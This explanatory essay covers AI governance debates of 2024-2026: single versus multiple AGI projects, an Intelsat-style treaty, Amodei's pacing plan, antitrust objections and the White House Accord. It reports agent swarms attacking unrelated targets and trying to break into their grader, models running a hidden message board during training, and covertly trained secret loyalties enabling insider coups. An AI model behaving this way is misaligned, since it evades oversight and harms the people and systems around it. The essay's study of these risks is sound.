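They have some evidence that *h* is low for China. In 2025 they pointed to modest government investment in frontier AI, researchers who still moved between countries, and developers who published their best models. Moonshot was still publishing model weights in November 2026, which would be unlikely in a race for world domination. But China's government could change course quickly if it believed that AGI was close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would try to prevent that with enforceable agreements, inspections and penalties, such as sanctions for a country that cheats. Any such agreement would have to settle how much each side must reveal before it can trust the other, which is the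 problem that defeated Baruch.

### One Western project or several

Governments that reject a race still have to decide how many projects to allow. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares having one Western project with having several.

Merging the projects would end the race among Western companies. Forethought thinks the benefit may be small, because regulation could also slow that race and competitors have reasons to expose one another's unsafe products. The effect on China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's chips might build a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it awkward to pause it.

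Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project would have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Forethought concludes that merging projects would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China.

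A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have more money and computing power than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitor able to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since it would not have to compete with other AI companies for the president's attention.

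Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good by concentrating power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10 per cent, lower than many others do. A higher estimate would strengthen the case for a merger only if merging made such a catastrophe less likely, which they doubt.

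Some supporters argue that a merger is inevitable because frontier AI will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought answers that a second developer can still make a profit if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. If one company pulled far ahead, the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

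Having several companies protects against an overbearing government only if they can refuse its demands. Anthropic could not refuse in June 2026, when it had to switch off two models. Merging the companies would give officials still more control.

### How insiders could seize power

If AI could replace most of the soldiers and officials a coup normally depends on, a small group controlling the strongest systems might be able to seize power by itself. The group could include a project's managers, the politicians who oversee it or both.

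Forethought explains why a single project would make this easier. With no competitor close behind, its leaders could keep the best models for themselves. They could also give the models a secret loyalty by covertly training them to serve a particular person when it matters. Outside experts might detect this, but with a single project, fewer people outside it would have the skill to do so. If the government and the project were closely linked, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally might control both.

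Several projects would give more groups the chance to attempt a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders at each of five companies have a 1 per cent chance of making an attempt, and that the other companies stop nine attempts in ten. The total risk of a successful takeover is then about 0.5 per cent. A single project with the same 1 per cent chance of an attempt would be more dangerous if more than half of attempts succeeded. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted coup, so both success rates are guesses.

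Forethought suggests several protections. The law could limit what a central project may earn, and forbid it to pay for political advertising or invest in media companies. The project could train and test the basic models, then let many private companies adapt them and sell access. It could also publish what its systems can do. But a monopoly can abandon such rules once it is powerful enough, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

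### A treaty modelled on Intelsat

Forethought returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The International AGI Project Series*. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them.

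The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy 23 per cent, and countries that obeyed the rules would share the remaining 10 per cent, whether or not they joined. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and the other countries could not make any decision without it, even if they all voted together.

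Two technical safeguards would back up the votes. Every data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could simply take the file. These safeguards go much further than MAGIC's protections against a dominant member. However, the project would have to reassemble a model to run it, and half of its computing power would be in the United States, so dividing the weights protects stored copies better than models in use. The note concedes that the United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches. As an alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

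The limit of 10²⁷ operations would leave a lot of frontier AI outside the project, because even GPT-6 Astra probably took slightly less to train, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that.

A fuller version of the note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, prefers this arrangement to a UN-led project, which might concede too much to authoritarian states or stall in the Security Council, as Baruch's plan did. It accepts that a group of democracies would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China. China would be joining a body controlled by its main rival, and countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Stalin refused a similar offer. The fuller version also says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", and presents this as a reason for the country to join.

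Forethought tentatively calls the project the most desirable feasible option, a more favourable view of centralisation than in its 2024 analysis. The note's author writes in a footnote that they have since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial pressure now seems more likely to make AI do what people intend. The author is also still unsure whether the project would be better than well-regulated private companies, given the danger of concentrating power.

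The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (summer 2026) describes how regulation might slow private companies without merging them. One option would require each company to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving its models. Outside auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check compliance. Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, which would delay when a new model could help design its successor.

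The group would prefer to limit the risk each company creates, if a government could run such a system well. Its example is a limit of a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it admits is enormously high. Three companies at that limit would have about a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, if their risks were independent. The group thinks going at full speed would be even worse. It also warns that a hostile government could abuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that this would be harder with fixed shares of computing power because every company would have to meet the same figures.

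## The 2026 call for a joint slowdown and an antitrust exemption

The AI Futures Project wanted regulators to slow AI companies down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that frontier companies also agree on limits among themselves, with the government's help. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Such an agreement might break competition law, so the companies would probably need an antitrust exemption. Officials in Washington suspected them of wanting a cartel.

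### From a staff letter to a plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

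The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. No head of a leading laboratory had signed the 2023 pause letter, but the 2026 statement was easier to sign because it did not commit anyone to a delay. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the statement, wrote that Demis Hassabis was among the prominent AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

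Altman visited Congress in August and called the letter "very important", according to reporters' notes that the blogger thezvi collected in *AI #179 Part 2*. He said he wouldn't use the word "deceleration", but that OpenAI had talked about the need to pace AI as models became more capable.

Amodei published his plan on Saturday 12 September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

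1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support.
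3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under Amodei's definition of pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't deceive people or attack computers well enough for researchers to learn much from studying them. Now that models can, he believes an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

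*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the two endorsements within hours. The three men run companies that compete fiercely for customers and staff, and Musk and Altman are personal enemies. Their agreement is some evidence that the alarm was real, but an antitrust lawyer would also expect to see such agreement at the start of a cartel.

### What had happened, and what Amodei predicted

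Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Measurements published after his essay support this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. METR also reported in November that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

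These results don't show that AI can do research without people. A project might need ten such tasks in a row. If the tasks were independent and nobody corrected the agent's mistakes, an agent that succeeds at each task 46 per cent of the time would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90 per cent, it would do so about once in three. A poor AI researcher could therefore become a useful one quite suddenly, which is a reason to prepare in advance.

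Amodei's other reason is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi adds that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that the company discovered this only after the hack. The late discovery is perhaps more worrying than the hack itself, because it suggests that a leading developer was not watching its models closely enough.

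*'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions an earlier cyberattack by another swarm of OpenAI agents, which had become public that week. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. That month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

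By the autumn, AI systems had been observed acting against their developers' wishes, but a catastrophe was still speculative. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

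The prediction quickly became distorted. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes agents "shutting down the internet" and causing billions of dollars in damage. A botnet's controller would want the internet to keep working, and Amodei's damage estimate is about a hundred times larger. For comparison, the malware NotPetya, which Russia's military released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate and is often described as the most destructive cyberattack in history.

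Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can judge the forecast yet. The evidence since September supports its claim about ability more than the rest. OpenAI's Astra models have beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but nobody was defending it. The internet has many defenders, and hijacking millions of different machines and keeping control of them is a much larger task than taking over one company's network.

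In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. If limited capability kept the risk low, the risk will rise as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. That is a good argument for slowing down, but it doesn't settle who should decide the pace.

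In *Demystifying the AI Discourse* (2026), the philosopher Hu and the legal scholar Sobel put "rogue" in quotation marks when discussing these incidents and complain that the debate has features that "conspire to stymie rational thought". Talk of a rogue AI can draw attention away from the company that gave it internet access and failed to watch it. This criticism doesn't weaken Amodei's first step, because careless supervision is also a reason for outside checks.

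### Why rivals can't simply agree

Under American competition law, companies are supposed to decide separately what to charge, how much to produce and how fast to improve their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether the agreements did any good, and they judge most others by weighing the effects on competition. A promise to train models more slowly closely resembles a limit on output, but a court might treat it more leniently if it were part of a genuine safety standard. If a company misjudges this, a court can fine it $100 million or more and send its executives to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

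Carmakers provide the closest precedents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the offence, or alleged offence, was agreeing to hold back a technology rather than fixing prices.

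Delay harmed the public in those cases, whereas supporters of pacing believe that delay would protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger public safety. The court refused to weigh whether competition was good or bad for the trade, and said that anyone who thought it was bad should ask Congress for an exemption.

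AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach one to the annual defence bill.

A narrow antitrust exemption would list what companies may agree on, such as shared safety tests and a maximum rate of training, and would leave every other agreement illegal. It could require officials to attend the companies' meetings, make the companies publish what they agreed, and expire after two years. A broad exemption would protect almost any agreement the companies described as a safety measure, including one on prices if they claimed that cheap access encouraged misuse.

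### What the law already allows

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, doubts that companies need a new law for much of their joint safety work. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for it than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. American law offers at least the options in this table.

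| Option | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows down by itself | Complete, since there is no agreement | Its rivals may overtake it |
| Rivals jointly ask for a law | Courts protect joint lobbying | Congress has to act |
| The Justice Department reviews a plan in advance | The department says whether it intends to sue | Customers can still sue |
| Companies register a joint research venture | Courts weigh its benefits, and damages aren't tripled | It doesn't cover limits on members' separate research |
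| The government sponsors a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for actions taken under the agreement | Officials must justify and supervise it |

These options cover a lot of ordinary safety work that doesn't require companies to slow down. Competitors could probably develop tests together, warn one another about incidents and study how to make models obey, as long as they didn't discuss prices or product plans.

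An agreement on speed is harder to fit under existing law. The law on joint research protects companies that work together on a project, but it generally excludes promises to restrict what each of them does outside it, which pacing requires. The Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing such an agreement. The government used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment during the pandemic. But that agreement was meant to get more equipment to hospitals. Using the same power to slow an industry down would go well beyond that precedent, and opponents would surely challenge it.

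A law that set the pace directly would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal limit aren't conspiring. Amodei moved toward this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Congress would take longer to set a speed limit than companies would take to agree on one privately, and companies would lobby over the details, but voters could remove the legislators who wrote it.

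### "So you can form a cartel"

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, responded on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. According to Godoy's report, he objected mainly that companies were asking both for regulations that would act as "barriers to entry" and for permission to coordinate, so "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

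An antitrust exemption is more dangerous when combined with strict rules on who may build frontier AI. A cartel that raises prices or stops improving its products usually attracts newcomers who offer something better, which forces its members to compete again. A licensing law that kept newcomers out would remove that threat. Anthropic was asking for both coordination and mandatory testing, though its thresholds would spare small companies the testing.

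In a post that Hendrix quotes, David Sacks told the companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, or that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He added that caution was good business, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits and customers were already avoiding unpredictable models.

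That works for moderate harms. Liability gives a company a reason to spend money preventing an accident, up to the amount it could lose in court. It works less well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company can't pay more than that. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no lawsuits. Customers also punish only the failures they see, and OpenAI itself took months to find its models' message board.

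The administration's position seems to have hardened during the autumn, judging by the term "moat-digging" in Law360's headline, which means protecting a business from competitors. Members of Congress were also divided. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) describes two Senate Republicans who attacked the exemption on the same day Ferguson did, though other senators had been trying to pass it. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies, not Congress, had a duty to make AI safe.

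Opposition also came from people who want much more regulation than Sacks does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. People who agree about little else distrust a private agreement among the largest companies, so the objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to safety rules.

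### Whether a company can slow down alone

The best reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Suppose a careful developer is four months ahead of a reckless one and cuts its pace in half. The reckless developer gains half a month every month, so after eight months it takes the lead and has the world's most capable models. The careful company has then lost customers and influence. If both had halved their pace, the careful company would still be ahead and both would have had more time for safety work.

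But a cartel could use the same reasoning. Suppose each of two companies spends $10 billion a year on research only because the other does. Neither can cut its budget alone without losing customers. If both cut their budgets in half, each saves $5 billion, and their customers have no better alternative. So by pacing, the leaders would give up some growth, but they might also save a large part of their biggest expense. Amodei himself says one benefit is that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

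How the companies use the time and money would help distinguish the two cases. An agreement to postpone expensive training runs would be a good way to raise profits unless it also required the companies to spend the savings on safety research and let auditors check. Amodei says that the time gained has to be used wisely, but a promise to do that can't be enforced unless it is in the agreement.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily also applies more strongly to Anthropic than to a company in fourth place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.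 Amodei replies in his November essay that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both claims can be true, and neither shows that Anthropic could have slowed the whole industry by itself.

### Slowing the leaders or keeping others out

Pacing doesn't have to limit who may build frontier AI. Unlike a licence that newcomers must buy before they can start, a limit on only the most capable models would restrain the leaders and let others catch up. People who worry mainly about concentration of power ought to welcome a rule that holds back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while smaller companies grow.

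Whether a slowdown protects the leading developer depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose the leader scores 100 points on a capability measure and a newcomer scores 60. If no developer may improve by more than 10 points a year, the newcomer stays 40 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead caps everyone at 110 points for the next year, the newcomer can close most of the gap. Both rules slow the frontier by the same amount, but only the first protects the leader's position. Amodei's phrase about limits on the rate of progress could describe either rule.

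A limit that covers only the leaders has a different weakness: it can't gain much time. Suppose the leaders are seven months ahead of the fastest developer outside the agreement. However much they slow down, that developer will reach any given level of capability seven months after the leaders would have reached it at full speed. The agreement can therefore gain at most seven months, unless the outsider slows down too. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is much longer than the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyberattacks.

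The true gain might be somewhat larger, because a company that trains its models on the outputs of a leading company's models will improve more slowly if the leader stops releasing better ones. Still, anyone who wants a long slowdown will soon want to include the developers who didn't sign. China could join by treaty, which is Amodei's third step, or the United States could hold it back with chip controls, which he also wants to keep. American newcomers would have to join the agreement or obey a law.

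At that point, pacing begins to restrict entry. Sacks saw this when he told the companies to stop pretending they needed evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". His criticism would be fair if a rule required a company with a mediocre model to go through the same process as Anthropic. But it would be wrong if the rule applied only once a newcomer's model was as capable as the ones that had caused alarm, because losing control of a swarm of agents is just as dangerous when the company is new.

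Someone also has to choose the limit, and the leading companies know the most but also have the most to gain. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Randomly chosen citizens have the advantage of having no stake in any company's lead. They would still depend on experts to tell them how dangerous a model was, and many of those experts work for the companies or used to. Even if the assembly were independent of governments, it would need them to enforce its decisions.

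### Evaluators with desks but no powers

The embedded evaluators matter because no company will keep to a slowdown unless it can tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors and that a bank that ignores them risks severe fines, whereas an evaluator invited by Anthropic can only complain.

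Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works among people with the same skills but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at the company. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

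The Enron example partly undercuts his argument. American law already required public companies to hire auditors. Andersen still failed as Enron's auditor because Enron chose and paid it, and also paid it a great deal for consulting. A law that made evaluators compulsory but let each AI company pick and pay its own would repeat that mistake. Bank supervisors are a better model because they work for the government, which also decides where to send them.

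Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "is not meaningfully independent" and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR's October review suggests that its staff are still willing to criticise the company. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could see. But the episode also supports Gyges's point about authority, because METR could publish its concerns but couldn't make Anthropic act on them.

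By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Its critics had not obtained as much from any other company, though a regulator would have obtained much more. To detect cheating on an industry-wide slowdown, the arrangement would need to cover every participating company, and Anthropic can commit only itself.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence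 Accord*), but the signatories described it as morally binding and left open the possibility of turning it into law later (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

Nothing in those commitments slows anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments include a version of Amodei's first step, outside scrutiny, but not the coordination he thought would make it useful for pacing. There was a little progress on his third step that month, when the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

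Federal enforcement continued alongside the accord. One day after the signing, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year and also covered METR. The FTC can demand documents without a company's consent, a power Karpf thinks embedded evaluators lack. However, its investigation concerns harm to consumers, and the most worrying incidents took place inside laboratories, before any consumers were affected.

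Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies in the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors may end up helping to write the standards they will apply, and the companies they audit will be paying them, as Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

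The accord does not limit entry. A company that hasn't signed can still train and release models, and a signatory that breaks its promise loses only its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. But the accord could affect newcomers indirectly. If large customers or insurers required an accord-style audit, a start-up would have to pay for one, and the six established signatories would have had a head start in shaping it. Congress could also copy the standards into a law that applied to companies that hadn't signed. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the threshold in that law would matter more than the accord itself.
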